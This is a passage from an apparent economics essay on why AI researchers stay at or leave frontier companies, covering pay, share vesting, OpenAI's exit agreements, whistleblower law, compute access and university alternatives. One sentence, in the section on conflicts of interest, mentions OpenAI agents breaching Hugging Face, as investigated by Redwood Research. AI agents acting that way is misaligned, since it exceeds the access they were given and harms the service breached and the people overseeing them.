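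But high pay does not prove that a company could not manage without someone. A ByteDance employee said the company deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in some core research areas, so that if a competitor hired away an entire team, the other could take over. The employee thought that even someone in a key position could leave without much effect.

### Why people turn offers down

Meta's pay offers did not attract everyone it wanted to hire. Altman told OpenAI's researchers that Meta had missed its top choices and "had to go quite far down their list". He put this down to the industry's sense of mission, saying that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that some things matter more than money, and one of Anthropic's founders publicly declined to match Meta's pay.

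These accounts of why employees stayed come from their employers, and staying was not necessarily a sacrifice. Altman had also said that OpenAI's staff would all do very well financially if the company succeeded. With stock pay averaging $1.5 million a year and the company's value rising, an employee could turn down Meta and still expect to become rich.

Other explanations had to do with the work. Meta's weak record in generative AI made some candidates hesitate, according to The Wall Street Journal. A ByteDance researcher said he turned down a competitor because the job combined too many unrelated tasks, which showed him that its designer did not understand the field. A doctoral student in Shanghai was about to join one start-up when another won him over with the promise of a university post. Many younger researchers reportedly prefer a central role in training a leading model to more cash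 now, since the role will improve every later offer.

It is not known why Tulloch refused Meta's offer. He co-founded Thinking Machines Lab and presumably had a large stake in it, so he may simply have thought the start-up would be worth more to him. His reason for later leaving Meta is also unknown. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he delayed his departure until the company had launched a new family of models, which does not suggest that he objected to building them.

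None of these people is reported to have declined on moral grounds, and almost all stayed at or moved to another company developing AI. Their decisions are good evidence that research conditions and future prospects (R in the refusal rule) can outweigh a large difference in pay, but they provide little evidence about stigma. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his shares would have begun to vest, is a much better example of someone giving up money for a moral reason. Others may have done the same without press coverage.

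### Pay at the end of 2026

High pay seems to attract people better than it keeps them. In the twelve months to August 2026, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to People in AI, a firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles. The numbers are rough because people write their own profiles, but Meta had the highest turnover of the four leading companies the firm compared.

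Pay is likely to stay high only while the largest technology companies can afford their spending on data centres. That spending will exceed $700 billion in 2026 at the four largest cloud companies, which increasingly borrow to fund it. If lenders become more cautious, or if another skill becomes the main bottleneck, the premium for today's specialists could shrink even if they are as good as ever. Anthropic's staff costs, at least, have fallen relative to its revenue, from more than twice revenue in 2023 to about 15% in the first nine months of 2026.

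Stock that employees received in earlier years has become worth far more than their current pay. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $97.17 on the first day, 19 November. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares or similar awards. The first day's rise added about $41 billion to the value of these holdings, more than eight times what Anthropic had spent on staff in the first nine months of the year.

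Current and former Anthropic employees held shares worth $232 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Divided among 5,300 employees, that would be about $44 million each, but former employees hold some of the shares, and they are distributed very unevenly. One model-based estimate that Cameron cites puts as many as 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 early employees above $100 million. If that is about right, the typical employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

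In theory, savings on that scale make refusing much easier. Suppose a researcher is choosing between ten more years inside at $1.25 million a year and ten at a university at $160,000 a year. Already having $10 million would cut the logarithm in the refusal rule from 2.06 to 0.66, but only if the shares that make up the $10 million have vested and she can sell them.

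## Company shares and what leaving forfeits

Shares make up most of what a frontier company pays its researchers, but they give a researcher the means to refuse only once she owns them and can sell them. When she leaves, she loses any shares she does not yet own and keeps the rest, though she cannot live on those until she can sell them.

### From grant to sale

A grant promises an employee a set number of shares, which vest in steps, usually over four years, as long as she stays. Many grants begin with a vesting cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. The shares for that period all vest when it ends, and an employee who leaves before then forfeits the whole grant.

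Some grants are restricted stock units, which turn into shares without any payment, and others are options, which let the employee buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant. An employee who leaves can lose her options even after they vest, because many companies cancel any she has not used within about three months of her last day. Anthropic's employees can buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, so a person with 100,000 options at that price would need $291,000 to use them all. If the shares were worth $83 each, she might also owe tax on a gain of about $8 million, and in a private company she may have no way to sell shares to pay the tax.

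A private company's shares have no public market. The company may occasionally arrange a tender offer, in which employees can sell vested shares to investors. It usually decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. After a public listing, anyone can buy the shares on a stock exchange, but employees and early investors are normally bound by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a certain period. A lock-up applies equally to people who have left and those who stay, so unlike vesting, it does not reward staying.

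### What an early leaver forfeits

Suppose an engineer receives a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years. The table gives the value of the shares she keeps if she leaves, assuming the share price does not change.

| Time of leaving | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $333,000 |
| 6 months | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 11 months | $0 | $917,000 | $917,000 |
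| 1 year | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 years | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

If she leaves after a year, she forfeits shares worth $3 million at the grant-date price. The company set the number of shares when it made the grant, so if the price has doubled since then, she forfeits $6 million.

The cliff matters only at the start, but its effect is large. With a 12-month cliff, she gains $1 million in shares by completing her twelfth month of work, compared with about $83,000 without one.

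A rising share price can make leaving harder even though it makes her richer. Suppose she will have $4 million in other lifetime income whether she stays or leaves. If she decides after one year, at the original price, her lifetime total is $8 million if she stays and $5 million if she leaves, and the logarithm in the refusal rule is 0.47. If the price doubles, the totals are $12 million and $6 million, and the logarithm rises to 0.69. That increase of 0.22 is larger than the 0.14 that corresponds to the Swiss wage premium for disapproved industries.

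She cannot just wait until everything has vested, either, because technology companies often give employees new share grants. If she receives another $1 million grant every year, and each vests over four years, she will eventually have between $1.5 million and $2.5 million unvested at all times.

### When a rival covers the loss

A competitor can compensate a recruit for the shares she forfeits with a signing bonus or a larger share grant, though the new grant may have its own cliff. If she moves to a university or leaves AI, nobody replaces those shares. Vesting therefore gives people a much stronger reason to stay in the field than to stay at any one company.

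Stigma seems more likely to move people between frontier companies than out of them. If AI researchers come to see one company as reckless and its competitors as tolerable, its employees can move to a competitor at little financial cost, and may even get a raise. But if researchers disapprove of building superintelligence anywhere, an employee who agrees has to leave these companies altogether and bear the full financial loss. Moving people between companies would do little to slow the field and might help the company with the best reputation.

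In principle, a donor could replace the shares that people forfeit when they leave on moral grounds, as a rival company does for people it hires. Doing this for 30 key specialists at $6 million each would cost $180 million, which a large foundation could afford. But their employers could respond by raising their pay, and people who were planning to leave anyway would have an incentive to claim a moral objection.

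### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vested shares are normally safe when an employee leaves, but in 2024 OpenAI's exit papers put them at risk. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that the exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who declined to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to Piper's report as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

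Under the agreement, a researcher could resign quietly and keep her vested shares, but explaining why she left might cost her millions of dollars. This matters because stigma spreads partly through people giving their reasons for leaving. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. He resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. He may have wanted privacy, but someone who had signed the agreement could have said little more without risking their shares.

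Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said that the family was doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. One reader offered to try to raise money to replace a substantial part of the equity.

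Kokotajlo's choice allows a rough estimate of how much he minded being silenced. If his family expected future earnings equal to its existing wealth, he was giving up about 43% of its lifetime resources, which corresponds to an objection of at least 0.55 in the refusal rule. If it expected four times its existing wealth, the minimum objection falls to 0.19, which still exceeds the Swiss premium. However, he had already left his job and was giving up the money to be able to say why, while the people in wage studies were deciding whether to take a job.

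After Piper's report, Sam Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He also wrote that he had not known about the provision. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. If OpenAI kept its word in Kokotajlo's case, he lost no vested shares, but he could not have known that when he decided.

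Several people dispute Altman's account of what he knew. According to Gizmodo, documents leaked to Vox suggest that he and other executives signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. His signature does not prove that he had read the relevant clause. In a court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his knowledge of the agreements. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov submitted the declaration with a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor. Regardless of what Altman knew, the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

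### Coxon and the six-month cliff

Jacob Coxon faced no such threat when he left Anthropic in September 2026, because he had no vested Anthropic shares to lose. He left two months before the end of the company's six-month cliff. The size of his grant is not public. With the hypothetical $4 million grant, staying two more months would have brought him $500,000, and he would still have forfeited the other $3.5 million by leaving then.

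Mills contrasts Coxon with others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Leaving cost them less relative to what they already owned. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he feared what pressure to race would do in future. His departure is therefore harder to explain as a quarrel with his employer.

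A new hire with similar doubts would have lost less at OpenAI. The company cut its vesting cliff from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025, and in December it told staff that it was ending the cliff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the change should encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares. Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, attributes the changes to competition for staff, which had shifted power towards employees.

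Hanna, the hypothetical researcher who is nine months into a job with a 12-month cliff, would already own $600,000 in shares if her company had no cliff. She could resign today without weighing whether to stay three more months for them. But ending the cliff also makes it easier to join. A graduate student with moral qualms can try a job for a few months, keep whatever has vested, and leave if the qualms persist. Some people who would have stayed away will probably accept a job on those terms, and some of them will get used to the work.

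### Anthropic's tender offer and listing

In early 2026 Anthropic was planning a tender offer that would let employees sell some of their shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). When the sale closed in April, employees had offered so few shares that several investors received fewer than they wanted, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

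The employees who kept their shares did well. Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and its public listing in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Even allowing for new shares issued in between, a share kept in April was probably worth about three times as much by November.

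The low turnout suggests that few employees were raising money to leave. A researcher planning to quit would have had good reason to sell, because she would need cash more than someone who expected to keep earning a salary. Some employees may have wanted to leave but decided to wait for a higher share price. In that case, their shares would have delayed their departure even after vesting.

The listing let employees sell only some of their shares. In August, Anthropic considered letting existing shareholders sell in the offering while imposing longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Existing holders sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the initial offering, according to Anthropic's (2026) pricing announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby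 Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that on the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could also sell up to 10% of the group's combined locked-up holdings.

That came to about 315 million shares. Later releases also include investors' shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the dates from the prospectus: up to 303 million shares on each of 15 December and 5 January, then up to 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. By then, holders will have been free to sell only about a tenth of the 15.5 billion shares and rights to shares under lock-up. Another 1.7 billion will be released shortly after the company reports its annual results, and the rest in stages over the following year.

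At the start of December 2026, many of Anthropic's new millionaires could not yet spend most of their money. An employee with $10 million in vested shares who could sell a tenth of them would have had $1 million before tax. The value of the rest can change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on their second, a fall of 21%. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, had also fallen sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

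### Independence and conflicts of interest

Once an employee has sold her shares, the money can support her in almost any other job. If she sells $10 million worth and pays 35% in tax, she keeps as much as the university would pay Hanna in 40 years. The company can still tempt her with new grants, but it can no longer take away what she has already earned.

A researcher who keeps her shares after leaving is less independent. Fortune (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company and was "stressing about" vested OpenAI equity that he could not sell and that he said was a huge proportion of his net worth. Ho was not campaigning against OpenAI, but someone in his position who was would have a financial reason to hope the campaign failed. A campaigner with $10 million in shares would lose $5 million if she helped bring about a ban on superintelligence that halved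 their price.

One critic is unlikely to move the share price of a trillion-dollar company, so this conflict of interest may have little effect on what most former employees say. It is more serious for someone who later advises a government, evaluates models or runs a large campaign. It can also encourage criticism, because a shareholder in one frontier company may gain by damaging a rival. Coxon's warning criticised both companies, so it was more likely to lower the value of his OpenAI shares than to raise it.

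Keeping shares in order to influence the company from outside would achieve little at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Employees other than the co-founders also receive a class of stock that has no financial value and lets them vote only on certain limited matters.

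The conflict also affects people who never owned any shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes how Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. A further $40 billion a year in funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. This money could create many more jobs for researchers who refuse to work at frontier companies, but those jobs would depend on the same companies' success.

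### Legal protection for whistleblowers

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about the dangers of AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

California has since partly met this complaint. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection from punishment covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report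 to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. A pretraining researcher who posts a warning on social media probably meets neither condition.

Other American laws protect more employees, but on fewer subjects. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a superior. Federal rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act also protects its employees if they report fraud against shareholders. An employee who thinks her company misled investors about a danger is therefore better protected than one who thinks it described the danger honestly but should stop anyway.

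In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can extend to public statements, but normally only if reports to the authorities have failed or the danger is imminent.

All these laws deal with retaliation. If a company fires an employee a week before her cliff for making a protected report, she can sue and may be able to claim the shares she lost. If she resigns because she objects to the work, she normally has no claim, and vesting stops on her last day.

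## Access to computing power

A researcher who leaves a frontier company keeps her vested shares but loses access to the company's computing power on her last day, however long she worked there. Few other employers can offer similar access. For someone who took the job mainly to do research, losing it may matter more than losing the unvested shares.

### Compute as pay in kind

When Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for Meta in 2025, he treated compute as pay in kind, a benefit that an employer provides instead of money, such as a company car. According to Windows Central, he said that candidates for other jobs used to ask how large their role would be, whereas AI researchers wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that most developers use to train AI models. He also said that having the most compute per researcher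 helped to attract the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Zuckerberg had a reason to stress this, because it suggested that people were joining Meta for more than the money.

Researchers without enough computing power may have to change research topics. beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, an excerpt from a Financial Times report, quotes Nur Ahmed, who studies companies' influence on AI research. He said that many of the researchers he and his colleagues spoke to had abandoned certain lines of work because they lacked the chips and engineers to compete with industry.

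Compute also seems to affect which results get noticed. Papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as other papers, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that citations rose only modestly with the number of GPUs, but more clearly with total processing power. Companies also employ famous researchers and publicise their work, so compute probably explains only part of their citation advantage.

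Finally, some skills need practice on large machines. Engineers who train a model on thousands of chips have to divide the model among them and recover when some fail. Universities rarely have staff for this, and their students may not learn it. One educator quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said of students with ambitious ideas, "we just don't have the GPU access".

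By a rough calculation, each OpenAI employee's share of the company's research compute at the end of 2025 cost about $3.3 million a year, more than twice the average stock pay of $1.5 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI was then using the equivalent of 1.74 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. About half of the company's compute that year went to research and training, which comes to about 220 chips for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. Media reports put OpenAI's bill for cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion, or about $15,000 per chip for the average number it had during the year.

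Most of this compute is equipment for doing the employer's work, so it is no more part of a researcher's pay than a crane is part of a crane operator's. The company decides which experiments to run, and many employees do no research. In the refusal rule, R should include only what the researcher would give up to keep her access. If Hanna, the invented researcher, would give up 20% of her lifetime resources for it, then R is 0.22, regardless of what the chips cost.

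Savings make it easier to live without a salary, but they are a poor substitute for an employer's computing power. An employee who left with $10 million and rented 220 chips at OpenAI's average cost would run out of money in about three years.

### What different experiments need

Pretraining a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Smaller models need far less. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimated how quickly university hardware could train several well-known models by timing a few steps of training and extrapolating to the whole run. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, originally trained a version with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on 64 GPUs in three days. With better software settings, four Nvidia A100s could train it in an estimated 18 days.

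Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, since a difficult task may need dozens of long ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 512 H800 chips for about eight days to train its early reasoning model R1-Zero. Leading companies' runs have probably become much larger since.

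The table shows how long different runs would take on four chips, a common number for an academic project.

| Training run | Type of chip | Time on four chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Pythia, 1 billion parameters | A100 | 18 days |
| Pretraining Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | A100 | 170 days |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | H800 | About 3 years |
| 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53 | A100 | At least 2,600 years |

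The last figure assumes that the chips always run at their full rated speed, which they never do.

Researchers need a lot of hardware to experiment on a frontier model, even if they don't train it from scratch. Each parameter normally takes up two bytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters needs two terabytes, or 25 of the larger A100 GPUs, just to hold it. Adjusting all its parameters in further training could require around 200. Company researchers can also compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training, which outsiders rarely see.

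Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments like these rather than record-breaking training runs, and that other companies show the same pattern. A researcher who leaves therefore loses the chance to test her own ideas even at a hundredth of full scale, because such a test would take at least 26 years on four A100s.

### How the companies pulled ahead

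Ahmed and Wahed called the gap in access to computing power the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), two years before ChatGPT. They examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and elite universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off. Text analysis suggested that unequal access to compute was widening the gap between large companies and less prestigious universities.

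Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson followed this with a 2023 article in *Science*. According to MIT Sloan's summary, companies' share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) ranked models by the compute used to train them instead of their size. Among the top quarter, academic laboratories' share fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues thought the divide might be smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories had unusually generous support.

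Universities have not recovered since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that are highly cited, historically significant or the best of their kind, so it does not measure who does the most research.

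The gap in computing power per person between industry and academia also seems to have grown. Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with industry authors at a leading 2021 conference reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. At the end of 2025, an average OpenAI employee's share of research compute was about a hundred times what a typical academic project could use. The two comparisons use different methods because companies no longer publish much about their hardware, but the growth is too large for this to explain all of it.

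The figure for a typical academic project comes partly from a small survey about compute that Khandelwal and colleagues ran in April 2024, with 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's chips at three out of five or lower. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) gives the same figures of about four GPUs and 85%, apparently from the same survey, so it does not show whether anything has changed. But Hao and colleagues' larger survey of 229 lead authors also found that projects most often used between one and four GPUs.

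The companies are still buying more compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic has made even larger commitments, although reported totals differ. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion from the company's October filing, and separately lists $125 billion in data-centre leases and up to $120.5 billion in deals with SpaceX. If none of these overlap, they add up to about $800 billion, the total given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By 10 November, an amended filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute (*Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, EconoTimes, 2026).

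Those obligations run for almost 20 years, and much of the compute will serve customers. The $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months is a better guide to what a current employee could hope to use. It comes to about $13 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, compared with an average staff cost of $1.28 million.

The five largest frontier developers, however, used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. A university could rent chips too, but it would be expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Cloud prices per GPU rose by around 30% in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes largely to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

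### Public computers

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers time on shared computers. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Anthropic's commitments for the following year average $35 million about every four and a half hours. The comparison is slightly unfair because the award pays for running the programme, not for buying all of its chips.

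An older American programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027. Access to the national machines is also uneven. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023. Hanna would probably do better at one of these universities than at a small college. A professor at one liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that it had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs.

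Some European public machines are large enough for serious pretraining. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the same generation as the H100. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000, and a Swiss initiative planned to provide 10,000 for the country's universities. Together these equal about 2% of the number of chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A training run that used all of JUPITER at 40% of its rated speed could reach the SB 53 threshold in about four months. But many research groups share the machine, and few could expect to have all of it for even a week.

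States and universities have also bought their own computing clusters. New York's Empire AI, a group of universities and research institutions, started with more than $400 million in public and private money. In 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100s, and Princeton had one with 300. Australian institutions had an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Since users don't all run experiments at once, one user may occasionally get dozens of GPUs, but may also have to wait, particularly before conference deadlines, when demand rises.

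A few hundred chips for a month would let a researcher who refuses to work at a frontier company run many more experiments. Public programmes could offer that to selected groups at a small fraction of what the companies spend, but they could not give every group as much computing power as a company team has.

### Research without a frontier company

Despite the gap, academics still do most of the published research on large models. Hao and colleagues searched 34,828 papers from eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024 for work on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks. They found 5,889, and added 613 that had been rejected by or withdrawn from one of the conferences. In the combined set, 4,851 papers had a senior author in academia and 1,425 had one in industry. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. At the conference that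 published its rejections, accepted papers used somewhat more compute on average than rejected ones, but the two groups had very similar distributions.

This is good evidence that people can publish on a small budget, but weaker evidence about what academics are missing. Only 13% of the papers studied pretraining, while almost half studied how finished models behave in use. Few papers reported how many GPUs they used, and when the researchers could check, 46% of lead authors had used more than their paper reported. Companies may also keep their most valuable findings secret, in which case conference papers overstate the academic share of research.

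Academics can do so much because some companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Small models have also become more capable. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, even though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

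Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, benefits greatly from open weights. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it fits on a desktop GPU that cost $1,300 in 2024. A trillion-parameter model would fit on a university machine with eight A100s if the researchers compressed each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of accuracy. Theoretical research may need no chips. Researchers who evaluate models for dangerous abilities can often use a company's paid online service, and *After the Award* (2026) lists the access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic have for outside researchers.

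Universities can also correct mistakes that companies have little reason to investigate. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, a model that links images and text. Researchers first credited much of its success to a particular training method, but more careful experiments about three years later showed that the method mattered less than they had thought. The delay may have led other groups to copy the method when they should have explored alternatives.

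Academics can still do other AI research, but they largely cannot study how frontier companies make their models. An outsider with a finished model cannot see when an unwanted behaviour appeared during training, or rerun the training with one thing changed. Companies withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. They can also study new models for months before anyone else can.

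### What a person who refuses loses

Losing access to frontier compute may matter little to a capability researcher (someone who works on making models more powerful) who has come to oppose superintelligence. She no longer wants to run many of the experiments that only a frontier company could afford. If she moves to climate modelling or robotics, a university cluster may be enough. Her R in the refusal rule could be close to zero.

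A researcher who left might still miss the work, because people can enjoy solving problems that they think nobody should solve. Her skills would also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold in 2025, so someone who left at the start of that year would have no direct experience of training on the machines it had by the end. This would matter if she wanted to return or to advise a government on what the companies were doing.

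Safety researchers can lose much more, because they may refuse to help build superintelligence but still want to understand the most capable models to make them less dangerous. How much they lose depends on their specialty. Those who work on theory, or on the inner workings of open-weight models, can continue almost as before, but those who study how training shapes a model's goals, or how to monitor AI agents inside the companies, may have to give up their subject.

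The difference can change a decision. The logarithm of Hanna's lifetime pay ratio was 0.65. If she does capability research that she no longer values, R is zero and she refuses the job when her stigma and moral objection add up to more than 0.65. If she is a safety researcher who would give up 30% of her lifetime resources to keep studying frontier models, R is 0.36 and the threshold rises to 1.01. She then refuses only if she would give up more than 64% of the resources the job brings her to avoid doing it, compared with 48% in the first case.

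A safety researcher probably also has a weaker moral objection to working at an AI company, because she thinks her work reduces the danger. Compute may therefore do most to keep the people most worried about superintelligence inside the companies. This may be one reason Evan Hubinger stays at Anthropic despite his fears. Even if critics of technical safety research are right that a safety researcher's work doesn't reduce the danger, she would feel the loss of compute just as much.

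Public policy could reduce this loss without funding a race to build larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public compute programmes prioritise interpretability, safety and security. They also suggested structured access, in which a company lets outsiders study a model under agreed conditions without releasing it. A safety researcher with such access could leave the company and continue much of her work with only a few chips of her own. But she would need the company's permission, and might not get it if she had publicly condemned its work.

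## The university as an alternative employer

A researcher who leaves a frontier company but wants to keep doing research will probably look first for a university post. In 2001 universities still employed about half of American AI researchers. Since then companies have hired many of the most influential ones and raised pay much faster than universities have, so a university is a weaker alternative than it used to be.

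### First jobs after a doctorate

In 2011, people with new AI doctorates in North America were about as likely to join a company (40.9%) as to stay in academia (41.6%). In 2022, 70.7% joined a company and 20% stayed. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index, which relies on the yearly Taulbee Survey of computer science departments.

The percentages do not prove that universities hired fewer people. If the number of new AI doctorates slightly more than doubled between 2011 and 2022, about as many graduates went into academia in 2022 as in 2011. "Industry" also includes banks and hospitals, where someone who objects only to superintelligence could work with a clear conscience.

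However, the survey counts only students who finish, so it misses those who quit to join a company such as OpenAI. In *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers*, Parekh quotes a press interview in which Naomi Saphra, who studies how computers process language, said, "I see students leaving." When she chooses doctoral students, she now has to consider how likely they are to leave early for a company. The survey also counts graduates as having stayed in academia if they join a company after two years in a temporary academic post.

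Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment data in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. Industry employed 48% of the researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. During the 2010s and early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021, and at that rate almost three in ten would leave within five years. The data end in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rate may well be higher now.

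### Academic pay

Academic AI researchers' average pay rose from $73,000 in 2001 to $87,000 in 2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues, but fell 22% after inflation. These averages include doctoral students and part-time teachers, whose growing numbers probably explain much of the fall. Across all subjects, faculty pay was almost exactly the same in both years, at about $80,000 in 2015 prices.

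The pay gap between universities and companies is much wider at the top. In 2015 prices, the threshold for the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the academic threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. For someone who could reach that level in either sector, with no savings and a whole career ahead of her, the logarithm in the refusal rule rose from 0.68 to 1.60.

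Most academics who leave gain far less than that. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities, and found that moving to industry raised earnings by an extra 63%. This corresponds to 0.49 in the refusal rule, about three and a half times the Swiss wage premium for disapproved industries. Stigma is therefore more likely to influence an ordinary academic than a star, but frontier companies mostly want stars.

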